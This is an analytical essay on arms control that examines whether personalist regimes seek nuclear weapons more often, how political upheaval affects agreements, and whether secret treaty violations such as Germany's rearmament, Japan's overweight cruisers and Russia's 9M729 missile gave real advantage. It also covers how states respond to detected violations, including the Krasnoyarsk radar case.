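Most statistical studies have found that democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that researchers missed a difference because they treated all autocracies alike. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the army, the security services and any ruling party. In other autocracies, a party leadership or a group of officers can restrain or remove the leader, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

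A personalist dictator has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons. He may need protection from foreign attack, but an army competent enough to provide it could also overthrow him. Nuclear weapons could deter an invasion, and the scientists who build them are less likely than generals to stage a coup. Few people can object to the cost. North Korea, for example, kept funding its nuclear programme during the famine of the 1990s.

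In a 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks test this on data from 1946 to 2009. For most of the period, they measure personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. They run each test with two lists of nuclear programmes because researchers disagree about the dates.

| | Updated Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years personalist regimes spent seeking nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
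| Share of years for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after adjustment | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

The adjusted odds control for a country's number of neighbours, military and industrial resources, and income, and exclude the smallest economies. The main models omit wars and rivalries because a dictator can cause them, so controlling for them could distort the estimated effect of his rule. When Way and Weeks added rivalries as a check, personalist regimes still differed clearly from other regimes.

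Part of the difference arises because personalist regimes run their programmes badly and so spend longer on them. Libya, for example, counts as seeking the bomb from 1970 to 2003 but never got one. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a regime starts a programme. In their simplest model, using the Singh and Way dates, this chance was about 2.5 times as high for personalist regimes. This is weaker evidence, because the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions of the result are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

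How personalist rule is measured also affects its association with seeking nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks count Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong as personalist dictators, but the political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose data they use, classes both as leaders of single-party regimes. Both men sought nuclear weapons, so counting them as personalist probably strengthens the association.

Their programmes also broke no promise, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist. The study therefore helps predict which regimes will be tempted to seek a forbidden weapon, but it does not measure how often they break agreements. On that question, Way and Weeks cite Miller and Sagan, who argue that democracies that join the treaty keep their commitments longer than autocracies do.

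China's place in this classification has changed. Way and Weeks count Mao as personalist but not Jiang Zemin, who led the country in the 1990s. CNAS (2021), an American research institute, likewise describes the leadership after Mao as collective. But Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands and ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018, so researchers might now have to reclassify China as personalist. CNAS reports that personalist regimes grew from 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010.

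### Supporting an agreement is different from complying with it

Democracies may be more willing than autocracies to support some kinds of arms control. A study by Tobias Risse, which the Peace Research Center Prague describes as the first global quantitative analysis of this question, found that democracies support conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but support nuclear arms control only when democracies lead the effort. One possible reason is that many democracies rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and distrust proposals from America's rivals. If so, alliances may explain the pattern as much as democracy does.

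A state's support for arms control is easier to observe than its compliance. Risse's dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), measures support using votes in the UN General Assembly. Risse coded 1,178 resolutions adopted since the Cold War by whether they would strengthen or weaken arms control, then scored each state's votes. These resolutions are generally not binding, so a government can vote for restraint while building up its weapons. Risse says that a state's position on arms control and its armament are related but not equivalent.

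Whether a state joins a treaty is also a poor guide to whether it complies. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but Dodge writes that the United States has complied with its terms ever since. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded the work the treaty prohibited. A researcher who looked only at membership would misjudge both countries' compliance.

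### Political upheaval can help rivals to sign

A new leader or mass protests in a rival country might seem a bad basis for an agreement. Vaynman argues that such upheaval, which she calls domestic political volatility, makes arms control more likely because it casts doubt on what other governments thought they knew about that country. The effect depends on what they believed before:

- Hedging: governments that trusted each other could rely on informal restraint. When they become less sure, they put the arrangement in writing and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Vaynman's example is the Lahore Declaration of 1999, which followed changes of government in India and Pakistan.
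- Risking: governments that expected each other to cheat saw no point in an agreement. When they become less sure, they may try one, but only with heavy monitoring such as inspections. Her main example is the INF Treaty.

In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers assessed how the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections had weakened Reagan. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Both sides had doubts, but they signed the INF Treaty that December.

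The same change in confidence can lead to different agreements, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a government gains 1 from restraint if its rival complies, but loses 3 if the rival cheats undetected. Light monitoring lowers the government's payoff by 0.1 and halves the loss from cheating. Heavy monitoring lowers its payoff by 0.4 and prevents the loss.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
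|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Informal restraint |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.45 | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 55% | −1.20 | −0.48 | 0.05 | Agreement with heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −2.60 | −1.35 | −0.30 | No cooperation, worth 0 |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat from 5 to 15 percent is hedging. One that lowers its estimate from 90 to 55 percent is taking a risk, since it still thinks its rival will probably cheat. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores what inspectors might learn about other secrets.

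Vaynman tests the argument on her dataset of pairs of states, measuring unrest with an existing dataset that counts demonstrations, riots and strikes. She uses logistic regression to estimate how likely a pair is to sign an agreement, and related models to estimate how much monitoring the agreement contains. In her 2014 dissertation, which covers 1816 to 2007, both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes. As she expected, the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations.

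Even if upheaval had a large effect, most upheavals would not lead to an agreement, because states sign so few. If a change of leader doubled a pair's yearly chance of signing from 0.5 to 1 percent, 99 out of 100 such changes would still bring no agreement that year. Uncertainty may also matter less than Vaynman thinks. New leaders may sign because they want different things from their predecessors, as Gorbachev did, and governments facing unrest may sign because they need to save money. Her test also can't show whether agreements signed during upheaval last.

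### Upheaval after signature: the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is one of Vaynman's cases. Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013 and two years later agreed to strict limits on enrichment and close inspections in return for sanctions relief. A later election in the United States helped end the agreement.

President Barack Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two short of the 60 they needed. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

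Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and Trump's own administration had twice certified its compliance in 2017. He objected that some limits would expire after 10 or 15 years, and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also thought that new sanctions would force Iran to accept a better agreement. Monitoring could not have kept the United States in the deal, because its government no longer thought the limits were worth having.

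Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. From mid-2019 it exceeded them step by step, announcing what it was doing while inspectors were still in the country. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67 percent. Iran, an autocracy, defected openly too, partly because it hoped to bring the United States back into the deal.

President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden could not give one. This problem grows with the length of an agreement. The deal's 15-year limits would have had to survive four American presidential elections. If each election had a one in four chance of producing a president determined to leave, the deal would have had a 32 percent chance of surviving all four.

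*Brakeman or booster* examines 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. The United States supported or extended a treaty in 15 cases and rejected or left one in the other nine. Eight of those nine decisions came after the Cold War, and only Republican presidents left treaties that were in force. The study concludes that conservative opponents of treaties in the Senate contributed to this change. It omits the Iran deal, which was not a treaty, and does not count the many years in which the United States stayed in its agreements.

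The INF Treaty shows how much the president can matter. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a banned missile, but stayed in. Trump withdrew over the same missile, though by then Russia had deployed it. Electing a new president can also keep an agreement in force. New START had about two weeks left when Biden took office in January 2021, and he quickly agreed with Russia to extend it for five years.

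An upcoming election can also affect negotiations. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks with a government that may lose office, and finds that this possibility can either help the two sides agree or cause the talks to fail. For example, a foreign government might settle quickly if it expects the next government to be tougher, or wait if it hopes for an easier one.

Some agreements survive far more upheaval than an election. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which limits forces in the Sinai desert, outlasted the assassination of the Egyptian president who signed it, the revolution of 2011 and the military coup of 2013. Both armies wanted a quiet border, and the United States gave both countries large amounts of military aid. A new government is less likely to leave an agreement if powerful groups at home benefit from it.

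### How each kind of regime tends to defect

Sorting the main defections by the kind of government in power at the time gives a rough pattern:

| Government | Secret violation | Open breach, suspension or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Germany in the 1920s; South Korean scientists in 2000 | United States (ABM Treaty, Iran deal, INF Treaty, Open Skies); Finland, Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine (landmine ban) |
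| Autocracy | Soviet Union (biological weapons); Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria (nuclear weapons); Libya and Syria (chemical weapons); Russia (INF Treaty) | Germany in 1935; North Korea in 2003; Russia (CFE Treaty, New START); Iran from 2019 |

Two other states are hard to classify as democracies or autocracies. Japan still had an elected parliament when it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaties, but military officers had great influence over its government. South Africa held elections during its secret biological weapons programme but barred the black majority from voting.

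Democracies have mostly broken or left arms agreements openly, while autocracies have done so both openly and in secret. The difference is probably real, because a large secret programme is harder to run where legislators and journalists can investigate it. But the evidence comes from famous cases rather than a representative sample, and one country made four of the open democratic exits. The record also has gaps on both sides, because autocracies are better at hiding violations and the governments that publish most of the accusations have less reason to look for cheating by friendly states.

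Differences in power could explain part of the pattern. The United States could leave the ABM Treaty without fear of sanctions or attack. Iraq and Libya would have risked both by announcing that they wanted a bomb, so they had more reason to cheat whatever their form of government. But power cannot explain all of it, because the Soviet Union was a superpower and still hid its biological weapons.

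No study seems to have compared how often democracies and autocracies break arms control agreements when both are equally tempted. We can therefore say how a democracy is likely to defect, but not that it is less likely to defect than an autocracy. In an agreement between the United States and China, an American exit after an election would be a serious risk even if China complied fully. If China cheated, its press and legislature would be unlikely to reveal it, so the United States would depend more heavily on monitoring and Chinese defectors.

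## Did secret cheating bring real military advantage?

Several governments have hidden forbidden weapons work for years, but a well-hidden violation can still gain the cheat very little. It may be too small to matter or never produce a working weapon, or the other side may have plenty of time to catch up. Five questions help to judge whether a violation paid off:

- Size: was the forbidden work large compared with what the agreement allowed?
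- Secrecy: did the main rival go at least five years without firm evidence of it?
- Capability: did it give the armed forces a weapon they could use?
- Response: when the rival found out, was it too late to restore the balance?
- Penalty: did the cheat avoid a serious loss, such as an attack, heavy sanctions or having to give up the weapon?

A "yes" always favours the cheat. Capability and response matter most, because together they decide whether a violation is militarily significant.

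### Germany before and after 1933

The German armed forces began evading the Versailles bans on tanks, submarines and military aircraft almost at once. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) describe the methods in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. From 1925, designers from the arms firm Krupp worked under a false name on eight types of artillery and a family of tanks, which they called tractors. German engineers designed submarines in the Netherlands, and German crews tested some of them at sea in Spain, Finland and Turkey. Some of this work may have been legal, because the treaty did not explicitly forbid German firms from making weapons abroad.

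Germany also used secret bases in the Soviet Union. The historian Ian Johnson reports in *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks) that nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and other specialists spent time at a flying school in Lipetsk. All seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there, and Krupp and two other firms tested tanks at Kazan. Johnson concludes that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results from these bases.

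The sums were modest. *Zum Problem der deutschen Aufrüstung 1933-1936* (Deist 1977) reports that the German army first combined its secret purchases into a single plan in 1928. It planned to spend about 350 million marks by 1932 on basic equipment and limited supplies for 16 divisions, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed ten. That was about 70 million marks a year, roughly a tenth of the 1928 military budget. The cabinet approved the plan and bypassed parliament by having a small committee review the spending.

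Germany's secret rearmament produced few weapons. In the spring of 1931 the army had ten tanks, all still being tested. A planning exercise in 1928 had concluded that Germany would have a much better chance of holding off a Polish attack once the rearmament plan was complete. In 1930 Defence Minister Wilhelm Groener ruled out even the thought of a major war because the army was so poorly armed, and Deist thinks this was still true in 1933. *Airpower in 20th Century* similarly describes Germany's early illegal measures as moderate in both extent and efficiency.

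The Allies also knew about much of the cheating. In December 1924 their inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its banned general staff and kept too much equipment. According to Koch and colleagues, when Scheidemann denounced secret rearmament in parliament two years later, the Allies had long known everything he revealed except the cooperation with Moscow. In their last report, in January 1927, the inspectors wrote that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The main penalty was that British and French troops stayed in the northern Rhineland until January 1926, a year longer than they might have. They left with many violations unresolved.

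Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and German rearmament soon grew far beyond the earlier plans. According to Koch and colleagues, Krupp had to supply 100 tanks by March 1934 and another 650 within the following year. In December 1933 the army decided to triple in size to 300,000 men. Deist thinks the next stage of rearmament, which the army had planned before Hitler took office, would have been too big to hide in any case. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription. According to Moorhouse's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, arms spending rose from 1 percent of national income in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and rearmament cost more than 60 billion marks in total. The army's 1928 plan would have cost less than 0.6 percent of that total, though this comparison leaves out the separate secret programmes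 for ships and aircraft.

Britain and France could still have responded when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. Koch and colleagues say historians agree that a French or British attack would quickly have driven the troops out. By then Hitler was exaggerating his strength rather than hiding it. The French greatly overestimated the size of his forces, while Johnson argues that Western leaders underestimated German technology. Past secrecy may have contributed to both errors, but Britain's unwillingness to fight was at least as important in preventing a response.

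Johnson is probably right that the secret work saved Germany time. Tanks and aircraft take years to develop, and many of the men who trained in Russia later helped build up the new forces. *German Rearmament and the West, 1932-1933* (Bennett 1979) also disputes that Hitler's arrival was a radical break with Germany's past. But the work before 1933 produced mainly designs, plans and trained men. Most of the weapons came later, when Hitler provided the money and rearmament was increasingly open. Johnson's stronger claim, that the wars would have been impossible without the secret work, is hard to test because nobody knows how many extra years Germany would have needed.

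### Overweight warships

The 1922 Washington treaty limited the size of individual ships as well as fleets. A battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and a cruiser up to 10,000, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991). Much of the known cheating involved cruisers, which several navies built heavier than they admitted.

Only part of the excess weight of the Japanese cruiser *Nachi*, finished in 1928, was deliberate. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the first design was right at the treaty limit. The naval staff then added torpedo tubes and other equipment, knowing that this would make the ship about 500 metric tons too heavy. *Nachi* turned out almost 1,000 tons heavier still, so about two thirds of the excess seems to have come from poor weight control. The discrepancy was larger for the *Mogami* class of the 1930s. Japan announced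 that these ships would displace 8,500 tons, but they actually displaced about 11,000.

The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and the United States 180,000, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, so Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one. If every Japanese heavy cruiser had been 20 percent overweight, Japan would have had about 130,000 tons, or 72 percent of the American limit.

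That is a real gain, and the extra weight included useful weapons. In August 1942 the Allies lost four heavy cruisers in one night when a Japanese squadron led by *Chokai*, a sister ship of the overweight *Atago*, attacked near Savo Island in the Pacific. But the treaties did not limit torpedoes, which were among Japan's best weapons, so the battle does not show how much the cheating contributed.

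The extra tonnage was also small compared with what Japan gave up and what the United States could build. A 20 percent overrun across all of Japan's heavy cruisers would have added about 21,700 tons, equivalent to two more ships. Japan gave up 415,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers under the 1922 treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The naval expansion that the United States authorised in July 1940 was about 1.3 million tons, some 60 times the hypothetical overrun.

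Japan faced no diplomatic penalty, but overloading weakened some of its ships. A typhoon in September 1935 damaged the *Mogami*'s new hull, and the navy had to strengthen the class. Italy also went unpunished. When its cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff discovered that it was over the limit, but Britain did not pursue the matter.

Germany accepted the same 10,000-ton cruiser limit in the 1930s but built its *Admiral Hipper* class at about 14,000 tons, and completed only three of the ships. Germany and Japan gained little advantage from cheating on naval limits, though *The Purposes of Arms Control* reasonably describes the cheating as an attempt to gain one.

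Other navies could respond legally, because the 1936 London treaty let its members exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did (Naval Gazing, 2019). Lawful building may also have weakened naval arms control more than cheating did. The 1922 treaty redirected competition from battleships into heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers it did not limit (Arms Control Wonk).

### Russia's 9M729 missile

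Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but its ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres continued. Ford writes that Russia openly wanted to end or change the treaty by 2004, and that it probably began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Flight tests began in 2008. The United States raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, and in 2014 publicly accused it of violating the treaty.

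American officials later explained how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed each side to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

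Russia has always denied this. It said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed foreign military representatives a launcher and missile container near Moscow. American officials did not attend, saying such a display could not prove the missile's range.

Russia also accused the United States of violations, citing the American launchers in Romania, armed drones, and the target missiles that the United States used to test its defences. It argued that the drones and targets met the treaty's definitions of banned missiles. The United States replied that the treaty permitted such targets, and that drones are reusable aircraft rather than missiles. These disputes were about how to classify equipment that both sides knew about, whereas the United States accused Russia of hiding a new missile.

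The United States has not published the test data behind its finding, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Ukraine later provided some independent evidence. In October 2025 its foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Reuters cited another senior Ukrainian official, unnamed, as saying that Russia had launched the missile 23 times since August. One reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is correct, Russia's stated maximum range of 480 kilometres was false.

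By early 2019 Russia had about four battalions with nearly 100 of the missiles, according to press reports citing Western officials. That was about 5 percent as many as the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed under the treaty. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, told the Senate in 2017 that, given where the missiles were deployed, they gave Russia no advantage in Europe. Russia could already reach many of the same targets legally with cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. But land-based launchers are cheaper than ships and easier to hide.

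The United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in 2018, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. Russia kept the missile that violated the treaty but lost the limits that had kept similar American missiles out of Europe and Asia. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles of the formerly banned range to the Philippines. The violation may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal, since Trump had also complained that China, which never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

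### Comparing nine cases

The table shows the answers to the five questions for these three cases and six others. "Partly" means the answer depends on how strictly one reads the question.

| Case | Large? | Hidden for five years? | Usable weapon? | Too late to respond? | Penalty avoided? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–1932 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Designs and trained men, but few weapons |
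| Japanese cruisers | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Better-armed ships, but the United States could outbuild Japan |
| Russia's 9M729 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Nearly 100 missiles, but the United States had other weapons and left the treaty |
| Soviet biological programme | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Enormous, but the West still had nuclear weapons to deter its use |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | No | No | No | No | No | American satellites found it before it worked |
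| Iraq's nuclear programme, to 1991 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | War ended it before Iraq had a bomb |
| Libya's nuclear programme, to 2003 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Libya bought equipment but never had a working enrichment plant |
| Syria's hidden chemical stocks | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Its opponents in the civil war could not respond in kind, but other states could |
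| North Korea's bomb | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | It kept the bomb despite heavy sanctions |

These are judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way. Counting "partly" first as a no and then as a yes shows how much the totals depend on them:

| Part of the test | Strict count ("yes" only) | Lenient count ("yes" or "partly") |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Secrecy | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
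| Capability | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Response | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Penalty | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Capability and response together | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| All five | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

No case passes all five parts of the test on the strict count, and only Syria and North Korea do on the lenient one. The strict count is too demanding. It excludes North Korea, which got the weapon it wanted, because outsiders suspected its programme early and imposed sanctions. Capability and response together measure military advantage better, and North Korea is the only clear success on those two parts.

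Three other decisions could change the result:

- If the weapon had to be ready before the cheat left the agreement, even North Korea would probably fail. It tested its first bomb more than three years after announcing its withdrawal, and much of its early plutonium came from fuel that it processed openly in 2003.
- If the German case ran until 1939, Germany would count as at least a partial success. But this would credit secret cheating with the results of open rearmament.
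- If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, it might have finished a bomb in secret. Its failure owed more to that decision than to the inspectors.

Japan's cruisers, Russia's missile and the Soviet biological programme meet every criterion in the lenient count except the one on response. In each case the other side had some protection that did not depend on catching the cheating early, such as large shipyards, nuclear weapons or missiles at sea. Rivals would have less such protection if the forbidden technology let a small lead grow quickly.

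### Does cheating seldom pay?

North Korea shows why a government might cheat secretly even though these counts suggest that cheating seldom succeeds. If each failed attempt sets a state back 1 unit and one attempt in nine succeeds, cheating is worthwhile on average when success is worth more than 8 units. A dictator who thinks a bomb will keep him in power may value it at far more than that.

North Korea also had unusual protection while it worked on its bomb. Attacking its nuclear sites was very risky because its artillery could hit Seoul and China did not want the regime to collapse. Iraq and Syria had less protection, and Israel bombed a reactor in each. The odds of success therefore vary greatly between states, and nine cases are far too few to estimate them for any one state.

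Cheating can also help a state later, by shortening the time it needs to arm once it breaks the agreement openly. Suppose a state needs three years to design a weapon and train its crews, then three more to build enough weapons to matter. Its rival needs four years to respond once it notices. If the state does all the work openly, the rival is ready two years before the state finishes. If the state does the first three years of work in secret, the rival is ready a year after the state finishes. Secret work can therefore determine which side is ready first, even if it has produced no usable weapons.

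Germany's secret tank and aircraft designs had this kind of value. Japan did something similar with the *Mogami* cruisers, first arming them with the smaller guns that the London treaty required for light cruisers, then replacing these with heavy-cruiser guns from 1939, after it had left the treaty system. But the head start is decisive only if the rival responds slowly. In the example, a rival that needed two years would still be ready a year early. Britain and France had about three years between Hitler's rise to power and the occupation of the Rhineland but did not use them well.

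The record may also be missing successes that nobody detected. Three such cases would raise the share of clear successes from one in nine (11 percent) to four in twelve (33 percent). But some weapons are unlikely to stay secret once they work, because a state has to reveal a weapon to deter or threaten anyone with it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a cheating state reveals its weapon as soon as it has one.

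This argument is weaker for weapons that a state keeps for a surprise attack or a major war. Soviet biological weapons might have remained secret for much longer if the Soviet Union had survived. Many of the best archives, including those of Germany and Iraq, also opened because of defeat or collapse, so historians know more about cheating governments that lost power than about those that kept it.

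Finally, violations may have stayed small because other states were watching. Monitoring was weak in all three of the clearly large violations in the table. The Soviet biological programme faced no inspectors, inspectors in Iraq checked only what Iraq declared, and North Korea had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. Germany's cheating also grew after the Allied inspectors left in early 1927. According to Koch and colleagues, research sped up, production of banned arms began to increase, and Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main site in Essen.

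Russia's treatment of its nuclear treaties fits this pattern. Ford reports that Russia complied with START and New START, which had inspections, while developing the 9M729, a missile banned under the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended. But the START and New START limits on long-range weapons also suited Russia, whereas it wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. Similarly, Germany's cheating grew partly because the army had new leaders and the cabinet had begun to fund the violations. These comparisons cannot show how much of the restraint came from inspections, but they are a good reason not to expect cheating to stay small or unprofitable under an agreement with weak monitoring.

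## What happens after a violation is detected?

Monitoring discourages cheating only if a state expects to lose something when it is caught. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". He thought the debate about a nuclear test ban had concentrated on catching violators and neglected what would happen to them afterwards.

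### Iklé's argument

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) considers four possible consequences for a cheat: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go further. According to Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He also thought that restoring the balance was a weak threat, because a cheat who escapes notice gains an advantage and one who is caught only ends up where it would have been without the agreement ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). A deterrent therefore has to leave the cheat worse off than it was before the violation.

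The incentive to cheat depends heavily on whether the other side responds to violations it detects. In an invented example, successful cheating is worth 10 units. If the other side detects it and responds, the cheating state loses this gain and suffers a penalty. If the other side detects it but does nothing, the cheating state keeps the 10 units. The table shows how likely a response to a detected violation must be before cheating stops being worthwhile on average.

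| Penalty, beyond losing the gain | Detection 90% likely | Detection certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even a certain response is not enough | 100% |
| 2 | 93% | 83% |
| 20 | 37% | 33% |

Perfect monitoring lowers the required chance of a response by less than 10 points in the last two rows. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 lowers it by at least 50 points.

Iklé doubted that democracies would respond reliably. Punishing a violator means spending more on defence and risking an arms race, which he called a "double sacrifice". The injured government may also not want to endanger other plans for its relations with the violator. Britain and France behaved this way in the 1930s. In February 1935, they offered to replace the limits in the Treaty of Versailles with a new security agreement, a month before Hitler openly rejected those limits. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany's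 fleet grow.

### Four violations compared

Koch and colleagues compared the responses to four violations by answering the same twelve questions about each. They are sceptical of arms control, as is their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, and they quote with approval the view that agreements work only between states that do not need them. Several of the questions are about the violator: what kind of government it had, whether it had accepted the agreement willingly, what it hoped to gain, what consequences it expected and how it resisted pressure. Others cover whether the agreement had loopholes, how easy the forbidden work was to hide and how clear the violation was. The rest are about who responded, what penalties and inducements they used, which side cared more and why deterrence failed.

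| Case | Who responded | What had some effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany under Versailles, 1919–1935 | Britain and France | Threats to occupy German territory | The Allies stopped enforcing the limits and Germany rearmed |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, 1983–1993 | United States | Diplomatic pressure and the prospect of better relations | The Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | UN Security Council, led by the United States and Britain | Threats of force | Invasion, though Iraq had already destroyed most of its weapons |
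| North Korea, 1992–2009 | United States, North Korea's neighbours and the UN | Threats, then inducements | North Korea kept its nuclear weapons |

Koch and colleagues conclude that the most important factor may be how much each side cares about the outcome. In the three failures, the violator generally cared more than the states trying to stop it. Germany, for example, gave way when the Allies were determined. It quickly met most of their demands after they threatened to occupy German territory in the summer of 1920, and it accepted another ultimatum in 1921. But Britain feared that a long occupation would destabilise Germany, and by 1927 the Allies were tired of enforcing the treaty.

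The study also concludes that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, that governments often break agreements they were forced to accept, and that agreements between two parties are easier to enforce than those with many. Four cases are weak evidence for this many conclusions. Germany was a democracy for most of the first case, and the claim about two-party agreements is based on a single success. The study also includes no government that was tempted to cheat and did not. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may look skewed, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. Many governments, however, have kept agreements that others broke, and comparing them with the violators would show whether the response a government expected affected its decision to cheat.

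### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Krasnoyarsk case is the clearest example of a state correcting a violation without anyone threatening force. The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that a radar in the wrong place would alert the other side that a forbidden defence might be coming. A country could make the launchers for a national missile defence quickly and in secret, but these radars took five to seven years to build and were easy to see by satellite.

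In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings eventually stood more than 80 metres high. Work had probably begun in 1981 or 1982, so even a violation this large went unnoticed for a year or more.

Former Soviet officials say they needed to close a gap in their warning network. A site at Norilsk in the far north would have been legal, but building on the permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They expected the Americans to find the radar at Krasnoyarsk and treat it as a technical breach. Some Pentagon officials suspected it had a more serious purpose, to guide interceptors in a national missile defence.

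The Soviet Union publicly said that the radar would track objects in space. Even critics of President Reagan's policy found this unconvincing, because the radar's face pointed towards the horizon rather than upwards. In an internal note, however, Katayev (1986), who worked on the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Almost two years later, the USSR delegation (1988) to a review of the treaty still gave the space-tracking explanation.

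Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership looked for a deal that would persuade the United States to drop the matter. From 1985 it offered to stop work on the radar if the Americans stopped modernising their radars in Greenland and Britain. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and other senior officials signed in November 1987, includes a last-resort option of removing the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

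The Reagan administration rejected all these offers and insisted that the Soviet Union take the radar down. It raised the subject in the treaty's joint commission, at summits and in yearly public reports. After the treaty review in August 1988, it said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. But Colin Powell had told Reagan in a memo that July, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, that his advisers were split over whether to declare a material breach. The Defense Department wanted to, partly to prepare for leaving the treaty. The State Department opposed it, and Reagan never made the declaration.

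The Soviet Union halted construction of the radar in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle it unconditionally, and a month later Shevardnadze publicly called it "a clear violation". Shevardnadze claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth, which is hard to believe given the memo he had signed. Demolition seems to have begun only in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory.

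### Why the pressure worked

Koch and colleagues mainly credit American persistence, but the United States attached few real penalties to its demand. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, yet he signed the INF Treaty nine months later with the radar still standing. He had stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986, but that was a response to Soviet violations in general. There is no evidence that his advisers considered economic sanctions.

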